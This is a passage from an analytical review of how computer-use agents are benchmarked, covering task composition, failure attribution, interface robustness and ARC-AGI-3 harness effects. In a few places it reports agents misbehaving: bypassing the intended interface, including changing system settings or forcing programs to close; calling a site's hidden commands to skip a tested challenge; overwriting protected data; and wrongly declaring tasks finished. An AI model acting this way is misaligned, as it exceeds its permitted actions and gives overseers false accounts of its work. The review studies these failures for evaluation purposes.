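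The researchers then added a planner, which was the same model without the extra training. The planner can see the page but can't change it. It gives the trained agent one short instruction, the agent takes up to 15 actions, and the planner reads a report of the results before giving the next instruction. Success on the held-out whole tasks rose to 58.1%. On tasks with at least three actions, the success rate was 33.3%, compared with 14.5% for the untrained agent alone.

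On the held-out whole tasks, adding the planner to the untrained agent gained 6.5 points, which could be chance, and training the agent as well gained another 12.9. The planner also had drawbacks. On single actions, which needed little planning, it lowered the trained agent's success rate from 80.3% to 71.5%. The complete system also made 36 calls to the model per whole task, compared with 21 for the untrained agent alone.

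To test whether any extra training would have helped as much, the researchers trained another version of the agent on a similar number of steps from whole tasks. With the same planner, that version completed 47.8% of the held-out whole tasks, about 10 percentage points less than the version trained on single actions. The difference is only suggestive after correction for multiple comparisons, but a gap of similar size on Online-Mind2Web was statistically clear. Training on single actions can therefore help an agent complete whole tasks, but a higher score on single actions alone isn't evidence that the agent has become better at whole tasks.

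### Early mistakes and recovery

For two parts A and B, the exact rule for combined success is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The independence prediction assumes that the agent's chance of passing B is the same whether or not it has just passed A. This assumption fails when agents repair earlier mistakes, when one cause affects several parts, or when the first part changes the conditions for the second.

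An agent's success rate on a single part already counts attempts in which it made a mistake and fixed it before finishing. In a longer task, the agent has more chances to notice an error, such as when a filtered list still contains an order that should have disappeared. If an agent succeeds at each of five parts 90% of the time, its predicted success rate on the whole task is 59%. If it later fixed half of its remaining errors, each part would in effect succeed 95% of the time, and the agent would complete 77% of the tasks.

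*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that poor recovery makes success on long tasks fall faster than a constant error rate would predict. Poor recovery alone wouldn't do that, because an agent that never repairs a mistake, and has the same chance of a fatal one at every step, succeeds exactly as often as a constant error rate predicts. For success to fall faster, later steps must be more error-prone, perhaps because an early mistake has left the agent on an unfamiliar screen.

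Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe failures of this kind in *OSExpert*. Their benchmark, OSExpert-Eval, includes longer tasks in programs that OSWorld also uses, such as GIMP and LibreOffice. Each task combines several of a program's functions, which adds complexity without changing the software. The five existing agents they tested completed between 0% and 8% of these tasks, though one of the five, Agent S3 with GPT-5, had come close to human performance on OSWorld. The agents carried early mistakes into later steps, and sometimes couldn't return to a valid state even after noticing that something was wrong.

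These results don't show how much of the fall came from combining functions, because they compare scores on the new tasks with OSWorld scores, not with scores on the parts of each new task. The agents may have been unable to do some of those parts even separately. On a separate set of precise actions in the same two programs, such as selecting exact text or tracing the outline of an object, none of the five agents passed more than 10%.

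The limit of 30 steps may also have contributed to the gap. Most of the tasks take an expert fewer than 10 steps and the longest takes 14, but Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people. At 2.7 times, a 14-step task would take an agent about 38 steps. The researchers report, however, that the gap remained when agents could take more steps.

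Liu and colleagues also built an agent that explores a program beforehand, records procedures that work and combines them into longer ones. It completed 33% of the long GIMP tasks and about 30% of those in LibreOffice. This suggests that the other agents lacked some knowledge of the programs. An evaluator could check this by testing each function separately. WorkArena++ (2024) tests combined tasks in business software, emphasizing planning and reasoning.

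### Repeated steps and shared causes of failure

Parts that share a cause of failure tend to succeed or fail together. An agent that misreads dates will probably do so in every row of a table, while one that reads them correctly may have no trouble with any row. The success rate on whole tables can then be much higher than it would be if each row succeeded or failed independently.

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test. Its 126 tasks are scaled-up versions of 21 kinds of task in which an agent calls tools to collect and process information. The easy versions involve nine tool calls, three for each of three items, such as countries or dog breeds. The hard versions involve 25, five for each of five items. If every call had the same chance of success, independent of the others, an agent that completed a share s of the easy tasks would complete s^(25/9) of the hard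 ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 60 of 63 easy tasks, which gives a predicted success rate of 87% on the hard tasks, and it completed 20 of 21 of those (95%). Gemini 3 Pro completed 55 of 63 easy tasks, which gives a prediction of 69%, and 16 of 21 hard tasks (76%). Both did better than predicted, as one would expect if shared causes make repeated calls tend to succeed together. But this isn't strong evidence of shared causes, because each agent beat its prediction by only about two tasks. The benchmark also counts a score of 90% or more as success, so an agent can pass with a small error.

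Agents can struggle with long tasks even when the steps repeat. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on very long, repetitive computer work. GPT-5.4 completed 11.53% of the tasks, while people completed 82.62%. *OS-Marathon* attributes the agents' failures to poor planning, inconsistency between repetitions, and missed final actions that the task implies but doesn't state. An agent could handle every repetition correctly and still fail because it missed a final action, so its performance on the repeated part alone may not predict whether it completes the task.

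### State passed between steps

The first part of a task can also change the conditions for the second. It may leave a menu open, change the page or produce a file with an unnoticed fault. A test of the second part alone usually starts from a clean state, so it won't include these problems.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how such a fault can spread. They let agents save successful sequences of tool calls as short programs and reuse them. This raised GPT-5.2's success from 87% to 90% and cut its token use by 79%. When the saved programs could also call one another, the model's success fell to 79%. In one failure, a program that looked up dog breeds returned an empty field for a rare breed. A second program expected text there and crashed, which stopped a third that was compiling an encyclopedia. The programs usually ran without errors, often 95–99% of the time, but a single empty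 field could make the whole task fail.

Some agents were worse off, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks whether or not its programs could call one another. An evaluator should therefore check both whether each part ran and what it passed to the next.

Yang and colleagues built their training tasks around such dependencies. Their system has 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, with 10,130 tools in total. In a typical task, the agent uses five services and makes 7 to 12 visits to them. Each visit requires information available only from the previous one. Some values also go out of date during the task, so the agent has to return to an earlier service and read them again.

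To compare this training with practice on one service at a time, the researchers trained two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each on 1,000 successful trajectories. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows across several applications, the original model completed 10.3% of tasks, the copy trained on single services completed 12.8%, and the copy trained on combined services completed 33.3%. On a test of customer service for a bank, the three models scored 10.7%, 9.6% and 17.5%, in the same order.

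This agrees with MiniWeb's finding that practice on isolated parts may do little to improve performance on whole tasks. But the trajectories on combined services also involved more complex tasks and a wider range of services, so equal numbers of trajectories didn't mean equal amounts of practice. A fairer comparison would also match the number of steps and the services in each copy's training data.

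After further training, the final version of the model still averaged only 32.3% on AutomationBench's binary completion score, compared with 72.7% on its partial score.

When an agent completes fewer combined tasks than predicted, scoring each part separately within those tasks can help locate the cause. Suppose an agent passes each of two parts 80% of the time as separate tasks, so the predicted success rate for the combination is 64%, but it completes only 48%. If it still passes the first part 80% of the time in the combined task, it passes the second in only 60% of the attempts where the first succeeded.

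The evaluator can then have a script complete the first part correctly and ask the agent to do only the second. If the agent again passes about 60%, the second part is harder from that starting point than in the original test. If it passes 80%, the cause is more likely to be the longer instruction, the history of earlier steps, or something the agent left behind that the first check didn't cover. To help separate these causes, the evaluator can run the second part with the history cleared but the environment as the agent left it, and then with the history kept but the environment as the script leaves it.

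## What tests of basic actions leave out

An agent could pass every test in an inventory of basic actions and still be unable to do the work those actions make up. To infer ability at whole tasks from a perfect checklist, an evaluator has to assume four things:

- Whole tasks demand nothing beyond the listed actions.
- The list includes every action that new tasks will require.
- An agent that passes a test has performed the action the test is named after.
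- The verdict doesn't depend on how finely the list divides the work.

All four assumptions can fail, but the evidence against the first matters most because adding more actions to the list doesn't fix the problem.

### Demands that exist only across steps

In the purchase-order task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a manager's chat messages change the rules partway through. The XLANG Lab points out that an agent that sticks to its first plan will fail "even if every individual action is executed correctly".

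Three agents failed the task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed an approval that arrived late. The open model MiniMax M3 missed that approval and also changed the protected row. A test of adding a row to a table might have revealed GPT-5.5's mistake, but no test of a single action would show whether an agent keeps checking the chat.

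Remembering a constraint, asking about missing information and checking finished work all depend on what happened earlier in the task. The lab tagged its 108 tasks with ten types of challenge, many of which involve demands like these. The average task has 2.7 tags.

| Challenge type | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Reconcile facts from separate emails, files, sites or records |
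| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Get positions, shapes, alignment or timing exactly right |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Work out where unstated information is, such as in an old form |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep many rows, events or records correct at once |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Decide which of several contradictory sources to follow |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | Edit or check images, video, audio or 3D models |
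| Tutorial following | 22 | Adapt a guide, video or earlier piece of work to the task |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Revise the plan when new information arrives |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that moves between observation and action |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | Notice a gap or an error and ask the user |

Tests of basic actions can measure visual precision, which can matter within a single action, such as setting a slider. Testing whether an agent can keep 40 records consistent or revise a plan requires a longer task.

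### Handled, blocked and untested

A low score on the tasks with a particular tag doesn't show that the tagged challenge caused the failures. The XLANG Lab therefore examined attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, and gave each challenge in each attempt one of three labels:

- **Handled:** the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, perhaps with a workaround that suited the task.
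- **Blocked:** the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason, or took a shortcut past it.

An agent can handle a challenge and still lose points. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant was $6,000 short, asked for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the application. It lost points only because of a fault in the grader.

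The "untested" label matters most when an evaluator wants to know what to fix. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks in which it should ask the user a question. It asks in three and completes them, guesses in three others and fails, and fails the remaining 14 before the question arises. Its 15% completion rate suggests that it is bad at asking, but it asked in half of the attempts that tested this:

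handled / (handled + blocked) = 3 / (3 + 3) = 50%

Training this agent to ask more often would address only three of its 17 failures. The 50% figure is uncertain, partly because only six attempts were relevant and because an agent is more likely to reach a late challenge on tasks it finds easy.

A model can also complete a task without facing the challenge it was meant to test. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with moving screens, the best result of the five models in the lab's comparison. However, it appears to have avoided the moving screen in two of them, so those passes are not evidence that it can click a moving target. It played the browser game with a script. In the other task, a hotel booking with a moving pop-up, it read the site's code, found hidden commands for opening the hotel and checkout pages, and called them directly.

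The lab concludes from these labels that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state, which is information that the instruction omits and the agent must find and keep up to date. The lab includes implicit-state inference, multi-item state tracking, conflict disambiguation and dynamic environments in this category.

The lab also calls these four the lowest-scoring types, but its table of raw scores doesn't support that. Opus 4.7's partial scores on them ranged from 45.1% to 52.5%, but it scored lower on moving screens (36.1%) and following tutorials (43.2%). GPT-5.5 fully completed 30% of the tasks in dynamic environments, more than twice its overall rate of 13.0%. The conclusion about hidden state therefore depends on the handled and blocked labels, which for dynamic environments come from only ten tasks.

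The lab also sorted the activity of five models into 15 categories and found that recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's effort, even though none of the models completed more than 14% of the tasks in these runs. In a separate analysis, in which GPT-5.5 labelled the agents' behaviour and people checked the labels, Opus 4.7 stopped too early or wrongly declared itself finished in 80% of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 83%. In 91% of its attempts, Opus 4.7 also spent a period retrying or rechecking without getting closer to a solution. The agents do try again after a setback, but they seldom find and correct the mistake that caused it.

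### Results by task length

The table shows the percentage of tasks that four agents fully completed in the June 2026 runs, with tasks grouped by how long the annotators expected each to take a skilled person.

| Agent | Under 45 min (25 tasks) | 45–90 min (21) | 90–137 min (24) | 137–163 min (21) | 163 min or more (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 0 |
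| GPT-5.5 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four agents completed any of the 17 longest tasks. The breakdown leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest overall completion rate at 20.6%. The four agents might sometimes be able to complete such a task, since an agent with a 10% chance on each would still fail all 17 about one time in six (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17).

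Length alone doesn't explain the results. If an agent had the same risk of a fatal mistake for every minute of human work, doubling a task's length would square the agent's success rate. GPT-5.5's 24% on tasks under 45 minutes would then imply at most 6% on tasks of 90 minutes or more, but it completed four of the 24 tasks (17%) in the 90–137 minute group. Even among tasks expected to take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents (average partial score below 0.3) and only 11% were easy (above 0.7).

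Newer agents do much better. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% binary completion and a partial score of 77.9%. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading, so these figures aren't directly comparable with June's. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which the leaderboard lists as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. In a simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task.

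Even strong agents often do most of a task but get something wrong, so their partial scores remain well above their full completion rates. The gap was 34 percentage points for Opus 4.8 in June and 36 for Fable 5.1. Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with over a trillion parameters, had a gap of 32 points in August, according to *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

Agents also fail at long command-line tasks, which require no clicking or dragging, so trouble with those actions can't explain the failures. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, the best performer, GPT-6 Astra, earned full marks on only 42.9% of 77 tasks.

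### Where 122 failures began

Dong and colleagues studied what caused failures in shorter tasks. In their July 2026 audit of five benchmarks, they set aside wrong verdicts and unclear cases, which left 122 genuine failures. They classified each by the earliest mistake that made the attempt fail, even if a later one was more visible.

| Origin of the failure | Failures | Share | Most common mistake |
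|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that had no effect (36) |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | Repeating a plan that didn't work (20) |
| Execution | 17 | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong place or control on the screen (9) |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% | |

In one failure, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". This agent would pass a test of clicking, because it failed by not noticing that its clicks changed nothing. If the classification is right, perfect execution could have prevented failure in at most 17 of the 122 attempts.

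The exact split is uncertain. Dong and colleagues count repetition as a planning failure if the agent couldn't think of an alternative, and as a feedback failure if it had a workable plan but didn't notice that an action had no effect. It is hard to tell from a recording which of these happened. Some of the repeated clicks may also have missed their targets, in which case a test of clicking could have caught the original mistake. Two model judges agreed only moderately on the categories, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

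*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that most failures began somewhere other than execution. People traced 204 failed OSWorld attempts back to the first mistake and attributed 110 of them (54%) to task reasoning and control, which includes forgetting a constraint, skipping a subgoal and misjudging progress. Two annotators chose the same category in 94.6% of cases before discussing them, but they were checking a diagnosis that a program had proposed, which may have increased their agreement.

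Zhang and colleagues also restarted 144 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 one step before the mistake. The agent completed 13.9% of them without help and 31.9% when a person explained the mistake and how to correct it. In the additional successes, the agent could evidently perform the necessary actions once it knew what to do.

### Gaps in the list itself

As Pham-Dinh and colleagues found with MiniWeb, a list drawn from existing tasks has the same gaps as those tasks. The ten challenge types have this weakness too. They describe 108 tasks written mostly by a small group of annotators, and two of the types appear in only six tasks each. An evaluator can add a missing item after noticing it, but can't show that nothing else is missing. No practical list can include every combination of actions, since 37 actions already form 50,653 sequences of three.

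An agent can also pass a test without performing the action the test is meant to measure, for example by typing a value into a slider's text box instead of dragging the slider. The XLANG Lab found that Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in 45 of 108 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 27. In some of these attempts, the agent changed system settings or forced a program to close.

Agents can also bypass actions on whole tasks, so an agent that fails the dragging test may still complete a task by typing. This makes it risky to apply checklist results from one interface to another. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) changed only how agents could act, keeping goals, starting states and graders the same. Agents using the graphical interface did best when it made the workflow visible, while success through the command line depended on which operations the available commands supported.

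How much of a task each item covers can also decide whether an agent passes. Suppose an agent completes a booking form correctly 81% of the time and the pass mark is 90%. It fails if the list has one item for the whole form. But if the list has a separate item for each of the form's four fields, and the agent fills in each correctly 95% of the time, it passes all four. It still completes the whole form only about 81% of the time, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81.

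Published lists of test items range from 19 operations in *WeaveBench* to 97 types of control in *ComponentBench*. A claim that an agent passed every item therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports what the items were and how often the agent had to succeed.

### The case for keeping inventories

One reply to these objections is to add the missing abilities to the list, and short tests can cover some of them. MiniWeb tests counting and comparison, and PrimBench includes a page that falsely reports a successful save. *Learn from Move* (2026) uses short, matched tasks to test what an agent can learn about an environment by acting in it, and treats this as a separate dimension from task length.

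Tests of basic actions work only if the instruction doesn't tell the agent to do what is being tested. An agent told to confirm that a file was saved may do so correctly, yet never check without a reminder. Other abilities can only be tested in long tasks. To find out whether an agent remembers a budget limit after 300 steps, an evaluator needs a task that long, so a list with many items of this kind is a collection of whole tasks.

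Guan and colleagues also favor keeping inventories because weak basic actions limit success on long tasks. For a task with five interactions that each succeed 80% of the time, they treat about 33% as the ceiling on completion. That figure assumes that the interactions succeed or fail independently. If they tended to succeed together, the agent could complete up to 80% of such tasks, and more if it could recover from a failed interaction or find another route. The completion rate cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest necessary action unless the agent has another way to get the same result.

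Agents still have trouble with basic actions in long tasks. The XLANG Lab's labels record problems with reading or using the screen in 50 of Opus 4.7's 108 attempts and 22 of GPT-5.5's, although the lab says that failures on its benchmark aren't about basic control of the interface. The labels don't show that these problems caused the failures, but in one puzzle the lab blames GPT-5.5's failure on unreliable visual search and handling of the pieces. An inventory that covered dragging could have helped predict that failure.

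Inventories of basic actions are most useful for small models, which still fail many of these actions. An inventory can identify which abilities are worth training, although in MiniWeb's training experiment, practicing basic actions improved whole-task results only when a planner gave the agent one step at a time.

### What an evaluator can certify from a checklist

A checklist test shows how often an agent produced each required result in the test's software, harness and starting conditions. If the grader also confirmed the method, the test shows that the agent used the intended action to get the result. A low rate is a good reason to doubt that the agent will complete tasks that can't be done without that action. A high rate justifies testing the agent on whole tasks, but doesn't predict how many it will complete.

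Tests of whole tasks should be as long as the intended work, and their instructions shouldn't tell the agent when to check, ask or look for changes. The evaluator should also report which of these demands each attempt tested. For example, if an agent has passed tests of filling in forms, filtering tables and uploading files, a company could reasonably let it prepare expense claims for a person to review. Before letting it submit claims without review, the company would need to see it complete a representative set of claims correctly, including some with missing receipts and some where the rules change partway through.

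## Testing agents on unfamiliar software and changed interfaces

An agent that files expense claims correctly in one portal may fail after the supplier replaces the date picker or the company moves to a different portal. Its success in the original software is weak evidence that it will succeed in either case. An evaluator has to change the interface or switch the software and measure the effect, which depends heavily on what changed.

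### What can be unfamiliar

| What is new | What can stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Goal, software and data | A description of a post instead of its title |
| Data | Goal and software | Another employee's inbox and receipts |
| Layout | Goal, data and functions | A typed date field instead of a pop-up calendar |
| Website | Kind of task | Another airline's booking site |
| Program | Kind of work | A different spreadsheet program |
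| Field of work | Screen, mouse and keyboard | A legal filing, for an agent trained on office work |
| Rules | Means of control | A game without instructions |

Changes in software, data and layout often occur together. A new website also has new data and a new layout, so a lower score on it doesn't show which change caused the drop.

Whether software is unfamiliar depends on what information the agent already has about it. The model's training data may have included the program's manual, a developer may have written tips for the program into the harness, or the agent may have saved notes from an earlier attempt. Evaluators who report results on unfamiliar software should state which of these they ruled out.

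Work in a new field can still involve familiar skills. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) applied a general computer-use agent to embodied AI, the study of agents that act in physical surroundings. They wrote programs that showed a 3D scene or a video on the screen, with controls for moving around and selecting objects. With only the software changed, the agent placed first, second, third and sixth in four competitions. However, it received instructions for each program, and two of the programs used specialised models to outline the objects it clicked on. The placings are good evidence that an agent can work in a new field through a well-made interface, but not that it could do so without one.

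### Mind2Web's split and the problem of training data

*Mind2Web* set the pattern for testing web agents on new software by scoring them separately on new tasks from known websites, on new websites, and on websites in new subject domains. Agents chose the right step less often on new websites than on known ones, but they did about as well in new domains as on new websites. This suggests that a site's design affected their performance more than its subject did.

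This split covers only the demonstrations the researchers used for training, so it can't control what the underlying model learned earlier. If the model was trained on much of the public web, its training data may include a "new" airline's booking pages, its help articles and other people's accounts of using it. The data may even include the benchmark's tasks and answers, a problem known as contamination. Developers rarely publish full training data, so an outside evaluator usually can't check. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a puzzle-solving competition, argues that models' reliance on broad knowledge has created new forms of contamination.

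Evaluators can make an agent's earlier exposure to similar software less useful. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) modelled six mock websites on widely used platforms, then removed the brands and gave the pages neutral addresses so that models would have fewer cues to memorised sequences of steps. They also invented new authors and titles for the book catalogue. But they left the text of the grocery and marketplace catalogues unchanged, and an unbranded hotel site still works much like other hotel sites.

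Keeping the tasks secret is another protection. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs several puzzle benchmarks, tests leading models on "semi-private" tasks, which it sends to model providers under agreements not to retain the data. It acknowledges that some of these tasks may leak over time, so it compares scores on the semi-private and public tasks. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have been exposed too.

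### Changing one feature at a time

Controlled variation avoids some of these problems. The evaluator keeps the goal, the checks and the harness fixed, changes one feature, and compares the agent's results before and after. Even if the model has seen similar software, the comparison shows whether the change affected the agent's performance.

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. A settings file controls the apps' appearance and content. The researchers ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. They used eight versions of the apps, including ones with a dark theme, a hard-to-read font, German text, and misleading content such as a banner stating that the task was complete.

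Kimi-VL, a small open model, averaged 63% success on the version of the software where it did best and 4% where it did worst. It did worst with German text and misleading descriptions. UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, had more trouble with the dark theme, but the other agents did not. Stronger models were less sensitive to these changes overall, though Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message still ranged from 75% to 20%. These models are now old, and the gap between the best and worst of eight versions exaggerates the effect of a typical change.

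Ullrich and colleagues also compared the variation within one version to the variation across all of them. For any one task:

total variance = average variance within versions + variance between versions

The total variation can't be smaller than the average variation within versions, so the important result is how much larger it is. For three agents, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice that within a fixed version. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance, so differences between versions accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the variance. Repeating the tasks many times in one version would not have detected any of this variation between versions.

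*WebPageBench* changes individual controls. In one task, an agent chooses a train's departure date from a pop-up calendar. In a variant, it has to type the same date into a date field. The site records the same event in either case, so the instruction and the check don't change. The benchmark has 87 variants of 25 tasks, and 82 of them change exactly one control. For a given control, Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap:

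sensitivity gap = success on original tasks − success on their variants

The published results combine originals and variants in one score, so they don't show the gap in performance between the two. An evaluator who calculates this gap should also look at each replacement separately, because an agent that does better with an always-visible calendar and worse with a typed date could have a gap of zero. *TimeWarp* applies the same principle to redesigns, using versions of the same websites styled after different periods of the web.

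*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under temporary disturbances, such as pop-ups, slow loading, incoming calls and fake search bars. It used 42 types of disturbance and 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on phones. Each agent attempted each task three times without disturbances and three times with them, and passed a version if at least one of its three attempts succeeded. All five desktop and web agents did worse with disturbances, by 13.8% to 42.9% in relative terms. The table includes two of these agents and the two phone agents.

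| Agent | Clean (%) | Disturbed (%) | Loss in points | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer (web) | 85.6 | 71.4 | 14.2 | 16.6 |
| WebVoyager (web) | 31.3 | 17.9 | 13.4 | 42.9 |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | 40.0 | 25.7 | 14.3 | 35.8 |
| AppAgent (phone) | 40.0 | 8.6 | 31.4 | 78.6 |

Three of the four agents lost about 14 percentage points, but their relative losses differ greatly because they started from different success rates. If Wu and colleagues had published only the relative figures, WebVoyager's loss of 42.9% would look much worse than Self-Operating Computer's 16.6%. The phone results come from only 35 tasks, and AppAgent went from completing 14 of them to completing three.

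Counting a task as passed if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts can hide a large loss of reliability. If an agent's chance of success on each attempt fell from 90% to 60%, its chance of passing would fall only from 99.9% to 93.6%, assuming the attempts are independent. The ten-step limit may instead have made the loss look larger. People finished every disturbed task they tried within ten steps, but an agent that needs several steps to close a pop-up may run out of steps before it finishes the task.

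Timing disturbances caused the largest relative loss, 35.3%, and appearance changes caused the smallest, 16.0%. Changing only the colour scheme is therefore a weak test of whether an agent can cope with everyday interruptions.

### The same phone apps for different users

Two people can see very different content in the same app. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled ten phone apps with posts, songs, chats and other records for each of ten fictional users. They tested six open-weight agents on 120 tasks per user, or 1,200 in total. Some tasks had the same target for every user, while others had a target from the user's own content.

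The agents' average success rate was 50.0%, ranging from 43.8% for one user to 53.1% for another, a spread of 9.3 points. Each user's average covers 720 attempts, so if the attempts were independent, chance would typically produce a spread of about six points. On tasks where the target and instruction were identical for everyone, the spread was 6.9 points, which chance could easily produce because these tasks had half as many attempts per user. The spread was 13.6 points on tasks with personal targets, but in those tasks both the target and the content around it differed between users.

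The best agent succeeded for all ten users on 25.8% of the tasks, and the worst on 16.7%. Ordinary variation between attempts lowers these figures even if an agent handles every user equally well. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task for each user would succeed for all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To show that particular users cause the failures, an evaluator would need to repeat the attempts for each user.

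The individual failures are more convincing. Agents opened a post with a similar title before they had scrolled to the right one, or chose the wrong video when the right one was already on the screen. An app with only a few sample records would rarely expose these mistakes.

The wording of the instruction affected success more than the user did. The success rate was 59.3% when the instruction named the target and 40.7% when it described the target, as in "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". Some descriptions may have fitted more than one item, so ambiguity could explain part of this difference.

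Park and colleagues also trained an agent with data from eight other users. Ordinary training gave it 55.1% success on the ten test users, and further training that compared its results across users raised this to 64.5%. Training and testing used the same apps and task templates, so the improvement is evidence that the agent can handle new users' data, but not that it can handle new apps.

### Learning unknown rules in ARC-AGI-3

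In all of these tests, the agent could rely on knowing roughly how a calendar or a shop works. Most of that knowledge does not help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that at each step the agent receives a list of legal actions and a 64-by-64 grid of numbers that stand for colours. The agent has to discover what the objects are, what its actions do and how to win.

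The score measures efficiency as well as completion by comparing the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. An agent scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline comes from tests with about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48%.

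That article, from July 2026, concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the public games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%.

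According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings kept the comparison between models fair. By the time it tested GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize was using two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the provider's own compaction. The table shows Astra's scores on the semi-private games at different reasoning settings.

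| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Changing the harness shifted the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. More reasoning helped a great deal when the harness discarded it after each action, but hardly at all when the harness kept it.

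Astra oddly did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. With reasoning turned off, it may have written more of its working in notes that the harness kept. But ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so chance may also have contributed.

### Whether a tailored harness makes the games less unfamiliar

The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games, so an agent that uses it still has to discover every rule. But it makes the way of working more familiar to the agent. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from summaries, and the Standard harness prevents both. The score of 62.7% therefore partly measures how well Astra performs without the kind of memory it was trained to use.

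The Standard harness is useful for comparing models through the same simple interface, but that interface doesn't suit every model equally well. A company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's products, which keep the reasoning, would learn more from the Provider Adapter score.

Developers can make a game less unfamiliar to an agent by building their own knowledge of the game into the harness. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's developers knew and 0% on one they didn't. ARC Prize originally excluded custom harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the developers'.

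Other harnesses fall between these cases. Zeng and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. The method doesn't reveal any game's rules, but it gives the model a way to approach games of this kind, and it suits games that always respond to an action in the same way. When a game's score was below 80, the researchers ran the game again at a higher effort setting and counted the better result.

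*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar approach. Each agent tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder did not train any model weights on the test games, so the agents could learn about a particular game only by playing it. The best version used an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

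An evaluator can test how much a harness depends on its developers' knowledge by freezing it and running it on environments the developers have never seen. If its score stays about as high on new games, the harness transfers to games of that kind. If the score also stays about as high on an unfamiliar accounting program, for example, the harness is more general.

ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but doesn't state the harness for each score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score came from the provider adapter. The benchmark still separates smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. The top scores are strong evidence that leading agents can learn hidden rules by experimenting, at least in games with fixed rules and clear goals. Experimenting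 is riskier in business software, where trying a button to find out what it does could send a payment rather than just lose a level.

### Measuring robustness, transfer and learning separately

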